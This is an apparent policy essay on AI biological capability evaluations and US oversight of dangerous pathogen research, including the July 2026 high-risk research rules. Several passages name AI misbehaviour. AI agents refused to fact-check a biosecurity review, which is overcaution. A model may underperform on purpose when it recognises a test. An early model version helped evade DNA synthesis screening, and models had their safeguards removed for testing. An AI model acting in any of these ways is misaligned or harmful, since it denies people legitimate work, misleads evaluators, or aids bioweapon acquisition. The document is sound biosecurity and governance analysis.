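# Dual-use research oversight as a model for approving and publishing AI biological capability tests

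## What AI biological testing is and why it is compared with pathogen research

An AI biological evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or help a person do, in biology that could cause serious harm. Companies such as OpenAI run these tests on their own models before release, and many outside groups run them too. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) names about twenty groups, besides the AI laboratories, that do or fund work on AI and biosecurity, including government institutes, charities, university centres and a government contractor.

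The tests are meant to prevent harm. A developer that learns its model can coach a novice through a dangerous procedure can add safeguards or withhold the model. But testers may end up with dangerous instructions or a reliable way around a safety filter, and a careless report can pass these on to its readers. This raises the questions of who, if anyone, should approve a test before it begins and who should decide what the testers publish.

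Over two decades, the United States has developed oversight of experiments on dangerous pathogens through conditions on research funding, local committees, central federal review, and review of papers before publication. Some people now propose governing AI biological tests in a similar way. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on what the tests involve, and they vary more than their shared name suggests.

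### The kinds of test

The simplest is a question benchmark. Evaluators put a fixed set of questions with known answers to a model and get back a percentage. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, asks for help with specialised laboratory problems. In the original study the leading model got 43.8% right, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field. Anyone with access to a model and the questions can run such a test. UK Government BEIS's *LABBench2*, an instruction page for a public benchmark of life-science tasks, gives the handful of typed commands that it takes. (Makers of the most sensitive question sets withhold them.)

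A model's percentage score on a biological test can depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer biology questions and is available only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on a test of biorisk knowledge. OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a refusal may hide knowledge, and that score was 85.0%. The company's indicative threshold for "High" capability on this test is 80%, which the model exceeds only when refusals are counted as correct.

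Agent tasks test whether a model can do biological work rather than what it knows. The evaluator gives the model a goal, a computer with biological software, and time to work, and the model produces something such as an analysis, a program or a DNA sequence. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies, uses two such tasks. In one, the agent must rebuild a published biological AI model from the scientific papers about it. In the other, it tries to get a sequence past the screening software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous material.

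Running an agent costs more than asking a model a question, but not much more. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a public benchmark of data investigations in biology, the three top-ranked models cost between $0.37 and $2.95 per test. The cheapest took about nine minutes and the most expensive about eighteen.

Safeguards-off testing can use the same questions and tasks on a model with fewer protections. A commercial model is usually trained to decline dangerous requests, and separate classifiers also block them. The evaluator learns little from a refusal about what the model could have done, so the developer switches off one or both protections. The evaluator then gets a better measure of the model's full capability, along with answers the public is not supposed to see. For a closed model, only the developer can arrange this. For example, OpenAI disabled its biological content filters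 for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a tester can try to remove the protections without the developer's permission.

None of this measures what a person would achieve with the model's help, which is the purpose of an uplift trial. The organisers divide volunteers at random, set everyone the same task, give one group an AI system, and compare the results. They need volunteers, time and, if the task is physical, a laboratory. The findings that Chan and colleagues collect point in different directions:

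- OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone.
- A trial with 153 people in a real laboratory found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete the tasks with mid-2025 models.
- A 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks found novices with a language model 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

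AI may well help with tasks done on a computer but not with laboratory work. However, Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, since the studies range from written benchmarks to hands-on work.

A laboratory study checks the model's suggestions against real biology, often using a harmless organism or system in place of a dangerous one. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 improved a cloning protocol (a procedure for copying DNA) over several rounds of a simple molecular biology experiment. The experiment tested the model's proposals and produced measurements and physical samples. Such studies require a laboratory. Researchers also have to assume that a model's skill with the harmless system is evidence of its skill with a dangerous one, which is plausible but not tested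 by the study.

Finally, testers evaluate biological AI models, which developers train on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The tester supplies a sequence or a design goal, and the model returns a prediction or a new sequence. Often only an experiment can show whether a new sequence works. Researchers used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory.

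Many people can run tests on models like these. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. Of the tools the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Open release also makes some safeguards easy to undo. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same thing happening to an earlier genomic model within weeks of its release.

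Biological models are getting harder to distinguish from general ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and pick the candidates. Accordingly, the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) range from troubleshooting questions to predictions of protein function and viral cell entry.

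### A current example: GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the models, divides the biological tests into those relevant to the High capability level, those relevant to the Critical level above it, and those that are only informational. OpenAI concluded that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that they deserve the Critical label but was not confident, partly because a model may recognise a test and underperform on it.

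Several of the tests were new, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of them. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI used unpublished results because the model might have remembered published ones. For EUREKA-Bench, the model had to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and graders scored accuracy and novelty separately.

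The firm Sequitur Research tested the model on simulated laboratory work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms, run the simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without further guidance once a run began. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform in a worse one. OpenAI has not yet decided what level of performance would be concerning.

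In the test most relevant to publication, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a "railfree" model, one with its safeguards removed, and had them try to draw out sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for ideas. They worked in a secure environment, and the details stayed within the testing group. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. It withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. The verdict is mildly reassuring about novices using vague prompts, but it is weaker evidence of what a specialist could get from the same model.

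SecureBio, an outside group, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives scores of about 61% on both the Virology Capabilities Test and an updated version of it, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, excluding refused questions. On evading DNA screening, the railfree model scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. SecureBio saw mixed changes and no clear jump in capability.

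The most important finding was that, with the outside classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

### Four things a test can make hazardous

People who worry about these tests have different dangers in mind. A test can produce a hazardous material, a hazardous output, a method for getting such outputs, or a finding that the model has the capability being tested.

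A hazardous material is a physical thing that could infect or poison someone. Only a test that involves laboratory work can produce one; a question benchmark cannot. Using harmless organisms in laboratory tests is meant to prevent this.

An output is whatever the model writes or designs. In the standard example, which comes from chemistry, researchers took a drug-discovery model that was normally set to avoid toxic molecules and reversed its objective so that it searched for them. Chan and colleagues recount that it listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. Somebody would still have had to make the molecules, but a list is easy to copy. Pannu and colleagues worry that such information, once public, could serve as a blueprint for people whom DNA-screening rules do not reach.

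A method is a way of getting the model to produce such outputs, for example a prompt that gets past the filters or a recipe for further training. SecureBio noticed that the early GPT-6.2 version sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one but kept helping with the evasion. The substitution lowers the immediate risk, but a user might later apply the same help to the dangerous sequence. A developer can often close a gap like this before release, as OpenAI did here, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

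The last hazard is the finding that a model can do something. A would-be attacker could use a score for screening evasion to choose a model, even though the score contains no sequence or prompt. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. Another example would be an accurate report that a named DNA supplier never checks its orders, which would be useful to honest customers but also to anyone who wants to place a dangerous order. Findings are hard to withhold because the purpose of the test is to produce them, and developers, governments and customers need them to decide what to do.

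The GPT-6.2 exercise with the two experts shows that testers can treat these hazards separately. OpenAI kept the outputs secret and published the finding.

### The comparison with pathogen research

Biologists have long argued about similar problems, and two of their terms recur in the debate over AI. Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve good and harmful ends. The drug-discovery model is a clear case, since a tool that can recognise toxicity in order to avoid it can also be used to look for it. This makes it hard to filter out harmful requests without blocking legitimate ones. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity testing, nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject matter.

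Gain of function means a change that gives an organism an ability it lacked. The definition includes uncontroversial work, such as altering a bacterium to make insulin. The controversy is about a much smaller set of experiments, such as altering a virus so that it can infect a species it could not infect before, to learn which changes to watch for in wild viruses. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for a category it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

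AI biological testing resembles pathogen research. Virologists alter viruses to learn what nature might produce, and evaluators remove a model's safeguards to learn what someone could do by misusing it. Both create or reveal a danger in order to prevent a worse one, and both must decide how much to disclose. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether either kind of work produces knowledge worth the risk, and whether the people who want to do it should be the ones to judge.

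Pannu and colleagues make the most direct case for learning from pathogen research. They argue that evaluators should concentrate on capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and should test for them before a model's release. They think asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague and misses accidents. For something more precise, they use a 2018 National Academies panel's list of the technical barriers to misusing biology, and match those barriers with AI developments that might lower them. Their argument is about what to test for, and does not by itself show that the committee-based approval system for pathogen research would work for AI tests.

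How far the oversight system for pathogen research can apply to AI tests depends on physical materials, the number of actors, cost and funding. A pathogen experiment needs an organism and a place to keep it, while most AI tests need only a computer. Companies, institutes and anyone with a downloaded model can run AI tests, and some agent tests cost less than three dollars each. A company that tests its own product may also have no federal grant to lose.

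Another feature is speed. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered its first findings on October 30 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The remaining feature is control of access. SecureBio could test the railfree version only because OpenAI chose to provide it, whereas a tester who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nobody's permission.

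## How US policy controls dangerous pathogen research, from 2004 to the rules of July 2026

The US government controls dangerous pathogen research mainly by attaching conditions to its grants. A separate federal programme, which has the force of law, registers laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. But the rules at the centre of the gain-of-function debate are executive-branch policies. A new administration can replace them without Congress, and administrations have done so repeatedly. The physician Gounder, in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewrites of the definition of gain of function in thirteen years.

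### From experiments of concern to a list of agents

In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink reported on how someone might misuse biotechnology research. It identified seven "experiments of concern" that it wanted scientists to discuss before anyone carried them out or published them. These would show how to defeat a vaccine; make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, more virulent, more transmissible or harder to detect; change which species it infects; or help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

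The Fink report did not tie these experiments to particular microbes, and it relied on scientists and existing local committees to review them. The government then set up a national advisory board, as the report had recommended, but for eight years no general federal policy required anyone to review research for dual-use risks.

In March 2012, during an uproar over two laboratories' experiments with H5N1 bird flu, a new policy required federal agencies to review the projects they were funding. Agencies had to identify projects that used one of fifteen listed agents or toxins, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and could be expected to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. They then assessed whether each of these projects was dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply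 to cause serious harm.

A 2014 companion policy gave universities and other institutions the same job. Each had to have a review committee, called an institutional review entity (IRE), and a contact person who dealt with the government. The July 2026 rules keep versions of both.

A list of agents is easy to use because scientists know which microbe they are working with and can quickly check it against fifteen names. But an experiment can be dangerous even if it uses a microbe that officials did not think to list. Coronaviruses were not on the list, so a laboratory could have made one more transmissible without coming under the DURC policies.

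### The funding pause and the pandemic rules

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily. The government spent the next three years working out how to weigh the risks and benefits, and lifted the pause in December 2017.

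A special review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" replaced the pause. The White House had published guidance on this in January 2017, and the US health department, HHS, adopted its own version when the pause ended. Reviewers asked whether a pathogen was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and whether the research would create such a pathogen by making one more transmissible or more virulent. These questions didn't require a list of agents. However, the HHS panel saw only the projects that funding agencies sent to it. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

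The DURC policies and the pandemic reviews ran in parallel until the White House merged them in May 2024. The merged policy had a much longer list of agents for DURC and a category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), meaning pathogens made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, so that they could cause a pandemic. According to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a news report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, more studies would have needed special review than before, although the White House had floated broader rules the previous year.

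The merged policy was fairly well received. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus in a New York Times interview because he found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The people who had to apply it were less comfortable. COGR, an association of research institutions, worked with the American Biological Safety Association to raise questions and concerns with the White House and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the research affected. Funding agencies still decided which experiments qualified for the tougher review, as Reason points out.

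The merged policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), suspended work that might fall into that category, and required a replacement for the 2024 policy.

The suspension soon caused an argument inside NIH. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would terminate or suspend projects. Its definition, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), included research that made a disease-causing agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged to fall outside the definition. NIH's leaders thought the staff should not make that judgement and ordered a pause for every project on the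 original list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

The government had missed its deadline for the replacement policy by the time Reason wrote about the subject in September 2025. The White House approved a policy dated July 20, 2026 and released it on July 28.

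### What the July 2026 policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies, which put risky projects through extra review. The new policy adds an outright ban on federal funding for some of these projects. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), describes the ban as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

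Research is DGOF if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful medical or agricultural treatments, or better at evading detection;
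4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote places "mirror organisms" under the outcome of increased harm. Nobody has made these microbes, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists think they could threaten all life on Earth.

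The seven outcomes are close to the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy, and Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of them back to the Fink report. The main change is that the new policy has no list of agents. UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that the policy applies to every biological agent used in life-sciences research. The definition of an agent includes any microorganism that can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism", or that can spoil food, water or equipment. Read literally, it covers even viruses that infect bacteria.

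Whether the ban covers an experiment therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about consequences. Many harmless experiments change which hosts a microbe can infect, and only this condition exempts them. The policy defines the consequences as substantial harm to areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge of patients that stops hospitals from functioning and lost trade in an important farm product. The policy also allows for an information hazard, so research might meet the condition because of what it reveals, even if the microbe never leaves the laboratory.

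HHS presents this as a move from "a limited list of pathogens" to the potential consequences of research. That fairly describes the change to the DURC rules, but it leaves out the 2017 pandemic reviews, which already depended on what a pathogen would probably do. The policy is new in applying a test of consequences to every agent and backing that test with a ban.

Judging experiments by their expected consequences can catch dangerous work on a microbe that nobody thought to list. But someone has to predict those consequences beforehand, and the reason for doing the experiment may be that nobody knows how it will turn out.

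The rules cover three categories besides DGOF. "Potential DGOF" research could produce one of the seven outcomes, with similar consequences, and agencies can fund it after a central review. Agencies cannot fund life-sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. For other risky research abroad, the funder must first assess the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

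### One proposal, from application to laboratory

Suppose a university microbiologist wants an NIH grant to test a new combination of drugs against tuberculosis bacteria. Some of the bacteria may become resistant during the experiments, though that isn't her aim. NIH is still holding the projects it paused in 2025, so the steps below describe the written procedure, not necessarily current practice.

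Before applying for federal life-sciences funding, every principal investigator must decide whether the project is DGOF, potential DGOF or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. This includes the great majority who work on nothing dangerous. Investigators must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, but the policy does not explain what "epistemic" risks are.

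If she answers "neither", her university attests that it has evaluated the project and that her answer is correct. A designated official, the institutional contact for DGOF, certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. Then the proposal proceeds like any other, though the funding agency is supposed to look for dangerous projects that applicants have missed. The new central review body can also audit up to 25% of negative answers each year.

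If a researcher thinks her project may be DGOF or potential DGOF, she takes it to her university's IRE, which has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Before she applies for funding, she and the IRE must write an initial risk-benefit analysis that considers the possible consequences for society. Early review makes sense because an experiment is easier to change before it is funded, but it also means that local experts do a fair amount of work on proposals that NIH may reject for ordinary scientific reasons.

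If NIH is seriously considering the proposal, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which the microbiologist and the IRE again write together. The plan sets out changes that will keep the experiments from becoming DGOF, such as switching to a weakened strain. It also sets out safeguards, which can include cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory or handle materials, and notice to journals before she submits a paper.

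NIH passes these documents to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for all federal agencies, which should respond within 90 days where practicable. The ITPRB checks that the project does not amount to DGOF and makes a recommendation. The July policy adds this outside review, but the agency that wants to fund the work, in this case NIH, still makes the final funding decision. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have gone further, according to the congressional auditor GAO, by creating an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research.

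If the microbiologist gets the grant, she and her university must accept the mitigation plan as a condition of the funding. At least once a year, the IRE checks that she is following the plan and that it still makes sense. The IRE can modify the plan, but NIH must review and approve the changes.

She must also keep watching for changes in the risk. If the risk of DGOF goes up during the project, she should stop and tell the IRE, the university's contact and NIH, so that they can decide whether the plan needs changing. Scientists whose projects never went to the ITPRB should also halt their research if it starts to look like potential DGOF, do the initial analysis with the IRE, and inform the funder. The policy sets no time limit for these reports.

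The rule is stricter when the research may have become DGOF. If the microbiologist finds that some surviving bacteria are resistant and also spread more easily between animals, she must halt the research immediately and notify the IRE, the contact and NIH within 24 hours. The duty begins when the research "may meet" the definition, so she must act even if she isn't sure. She can lose federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise DGOF or failing to report it.

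This system leaves most of the early judgement to the investigator. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, likes this because investigators know their own work best. But investigators also have the strongest interest in getting the grant, and the obvious way to avoid months of extra review is to tick "neither". The audits and penalties are meant to counter that temptation, but they may also frighten careful people into reporting everything, which would fill the IREs with harmless projects. Whether under-reporting or over-reporting is more common will depend a lot on how clear the categories are to scientists.

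### The dispute over the wording

The day after the release of the July 2026 rules, the microbiologists' society ASM (2026) complained that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and potential DGOF research ambiguous. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, said officials could implement the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research generally.

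The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time that several experts had called the 2025 executive order vague and overly broad. The new policy follows much of the order's language, so the government had reason to expect similar criticism.

On the line between the two categories, I think ASM's complaint is borne out by the text.

A project is DGOF if it has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, and potential DGOF if it "could potentially result" in one. Under the policy, an outcome has that potential if relevant experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define how likely an outcome must be for the risk to be substantial. In the tuberculosis example, bacteria that survive exposure to a drug often become resistant. One reviewer could reasonably call that a non-trivial likelihood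 and send the project to the ITPRB, while another could call it a substantial risk and refuse to fund the project.

Oddly, the middle category, with its review and mitigation plan, does not cover a scientist who produces one of the listed outcomes on purpose. If the microbiologist set out to grow resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises, her project would be DGOF if it could have significant consequences and would fall outside both categories if it could not.

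A researcher might appeal to a footnote that lets reviewers weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harms, which makes the ban less absolute than it looks. But according to 虎嗅网, scientists find this language so broad that they can't easily judge in advance whether an experiment would break the rules.

Even the definition of the risk mitigation plan is confusing. It ends with a warning that the plan is not a way to allow DGOF or potential DGOF research, yet potential DGOF research is what the plan is for. Perhaps the drafters meant that the plan should change a project until it no longer belongs in either category, but they didn't write that.

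The projects NIH paused under the 2025 order show that officials with a broad definition and no agreed test can restrict a wide range of research. Some of the paused projects studied tuberculosis, which kills many people but spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics quoted by 虎嗅网 doubt that these studies belong with research that might start a pandemic. They have the same doubt about some paused antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. NIH paused these projects before the new policy existed, so they aren't evidence of how anyone will apply it.

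The government argues that the new rules are clearer than the old ones. In the July 28 press release, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that they replace weak oversight with "clear, enforceable safeguards", and HHS added that they preserve work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, describes "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective policies, and says the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research.

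HHS made these statements before ASM and Lipsitch spoke, and does not seem to have answered them directly since. It has a point about having one standard, since a university no longer needs to work out which of several overlapping policies applies to a project. But a single standard can still be vague, and HHS doesn't explain in either statement where potential DGOF ends and DGOF begins.

Supporters have a better argument for leaving some of this open. Wain-Hobson thinks grey areas are best handled by case-by-case oversight, because no set of lists can cover everything biologists might do. That is a good reason to avoid a fixed list of microbes, but an agency could still publish worked examples or a rough threshold for "substantial". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) similarly recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with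 objective, defined criteria for DGOF.

ASM objects to more than the wording. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Clearer guidance would not settle that disagreement, but it would settle many of the others, so the timetable matters.

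### The deadlines

The policy's deadlines run from July 20, 2026, the date on the document, and not from its release eight days later.

| Deadline | What is due | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | The ITPRB | No known announcement that it exists |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Agency guidance for research institutions | Apparently missed by NIH; unclear for other agencies |
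| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | List of foreign entities of concern | Unclear |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | An IRE, a DGOF contact and staff training at each institution; new terms in federal awards | Not yet due |

The evidence that NIH missed its November deadline is indirect but fairly strong. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, included NIH notices as recent as November 16. On November 24 it still listed the July policy among future changes to watch and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) also mentioned no guidance when it summarised the policy on November 17.

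The evidence about the ITPRB is weaker because officials could have appointed its members without announcing it. However, the policy requires the body to provide their names, and ASPR promises that the body will be "public-facing".

The policy is unclear about when implementation guidance is due. Its opening section gives departments and agencies 180 days to issue it, while the section on implementation gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. The longer period may be for each department's changes to its own review processes and grant terms, and the shorter one for instructions to research institutions, but the policy doesn't say so. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure, so by NIH's own reading its guidance was due by November 17.

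A delay prolongs the 2025 suspension, which stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review mechanisms. Until then, no body exists to review the 40 paused projects. A delay also shortens the time universities have to prepare, which the timetable set at 60 days between receiving the guidance and having their IREs ready. If NIH issues the guidance on January 16, the IREs will be due the same day.

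## Whether an AI biological test counts as research that needs approval

Under the July 2026 policy, purely computational (in silico) research is not prohibited "unless it involves an entity of concern". The U.S. Government applies this to developing models and software, and even to using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if the design came from a computer.

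Under this policy, then, a scientist may use a federal grant to have a model design a more transmissible virus, as long as nobody plans to make it. There is some justification for this, since a design can't infect anyone, many designs don't work, and a ban on every computer model of a dangerous pathogen would probably prohibit a lot of vaccine research. But someone other than the grant recipient could still make the virus.

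The same paragraph commits the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to convening an interagency group on AI and biology that will cover computational research. The group's only stated task in the policy is to "monitor advancements", though Nextgov describes it as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. The policy sets no date for a first meeting, names no members, and gives the group no power to review or stop a project. The group could presumably recommend new rules, but nobody running an AI test needs its approval.

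### What a university would have to work out

The exemption's wording, "not prohibited", is weaker than "not covered". Potential DGOF research isn't prohibited either, but it still needs central review, so the exemption could lift only the funding ban and leave every other duty in place. The sentence just before it suggests that the other duties don't apply either, because a policy that "applies" when someone plans to make an agent presumably doesn't apply earlier.

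Suppose a computer scientist at a university with NIH grants wants to test how well an AI agent can redesign a viral protein. The university must evaluate all life-sciences research on its premises against the policy's definitions, regardless of who funds it. Life-sciences research means research that studies or uses living organisms, viruses or their products, expressly including bioinformatics. Her test probably fits this definition, although she may not see herself as a life scientist and the university may not think to ask her.

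A researcher who wants federal money for the test must also attest that it is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. She might hesitate because an information hazard can satisfy the condition about consequences, and a report that showed people how to get dangerous designs out of a model would be such a hazard.

That probably doesn't make her test DGOF. Both categories begin with "research with a biological agent", and the policy defines agents as microorganisms, infectious material and their components. A sequence stored on a computer is none of these, so her project would lack an agent even if her report met the condition about consequences.

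The most natural reading is that the university evaluates the test, records that it belongs in neither category, and lets it go ahead. But if the words "with a biological agent" already excluded computer work, the drafters had no need to write an exemption. A cautious compliance officer could cite informational risk and send the test to the IRE, while one at another university could decide that the policy did not apply at all. NIH could settle this with a sentence or two in its overdue guidance.

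It's also unclear when a plan to make something begins. A grant application that promises to synthesise the best designs plainly contains one. The case is less clear if the computer scientist has no such plan but gives her results to a virologist, who starts thinking about making the designs. The virologist would need to assess her own proposal, but by then at least two people would have the designs.

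The exception for entities of concern also creates uncertainty for universities that want to test open-weight models on their own computers, because many of these models come from Chinese companies. The policy's table of categories defines the forbidden work as research conducted in a country of concern, or conducted abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Testing a downloaded Chinese model in Boston fits neither description. However, the exemption is worded more loosely and does not apply if the research "involves" an entity of concern. The narrower definition should govern, but a university that relies on it wrongly could be spending federal money on research the policy bans.

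### How the 2024 policy treated computational work

The policy that the July rules replaced was clearer on this point (United States Government, 2024). Its implementation guidance states that the policy's scope "does not cover in silico research" (United States Government, 2024). Universities were therefore not required to review such research, but they did have some advice to follow.

The guidance advised institutions to voluntarily oversee computational research, regardless of who funded it, if it could produce a model that directly enabled the design of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) or a new biological agent or toxin. Examples included models built to predict which genetic changes would make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies. Institutions were to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should happen, and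 plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. The possible outcomes of a review included publishing all of the work, part of it or none of it.

The July policy contains none of this advice, although it keeps much of the rest of the earlier text. It uses the same definition of life sciences and almost the same wording for the test of whether experts would expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The drafters evidently worked from the old text and chose to replace its page of guidance on computational work with an exemption and a monitoring group.

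The loss matters less for people who test models than for people who build them, because the 2024 advice was mainly about developing dual-use models. A university testing somebody else's model would have had to adapt the advice, but researchers could still learn from it which questions to ask and whom to consult.

The 2024 definition of DURC was also a better match for the hazards of an AI test. It covered research expected to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misapply with little or no modification, which fits a working jailbreak. But DURC review was required only for research that involved a listed agent and a listed experimental outcome, so the definition did not bring AI tests under review.

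### Five tests under the July 2026 definitions

The table assumes that a university with federal life-sciences funding runs the first four tests. The company in the last test has no such funding.

| Test | Position under the policy | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Neither DGOF nor potential DGOF | No biological agent |
| Safeguards-off agent design task | Not prohibited | The computational exemption |
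| Novice laboratory trial with harmless organisms | Neither, once the university has evaluated it | The condition about consequences |
| Bacteriophage designed by a model, then synthesised | Open to the policy once someone plans to make it, but very probably neither | The plan to create an agent, then the condition about consequences |
| Company's privately funded test | Outside the required oversight | The list of who must comply |

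The question benchmark is the easiest case to classify because the evaluator only sends questions to a model and marks the answers, with no microbe involved. It arguably isn't life-sciences research at all, since it studies a model and not an organism. The content of the questions doesn't affect the classification, so a benchmark about brewing yeast is treated the same as one about the most sensitive parts of virology.

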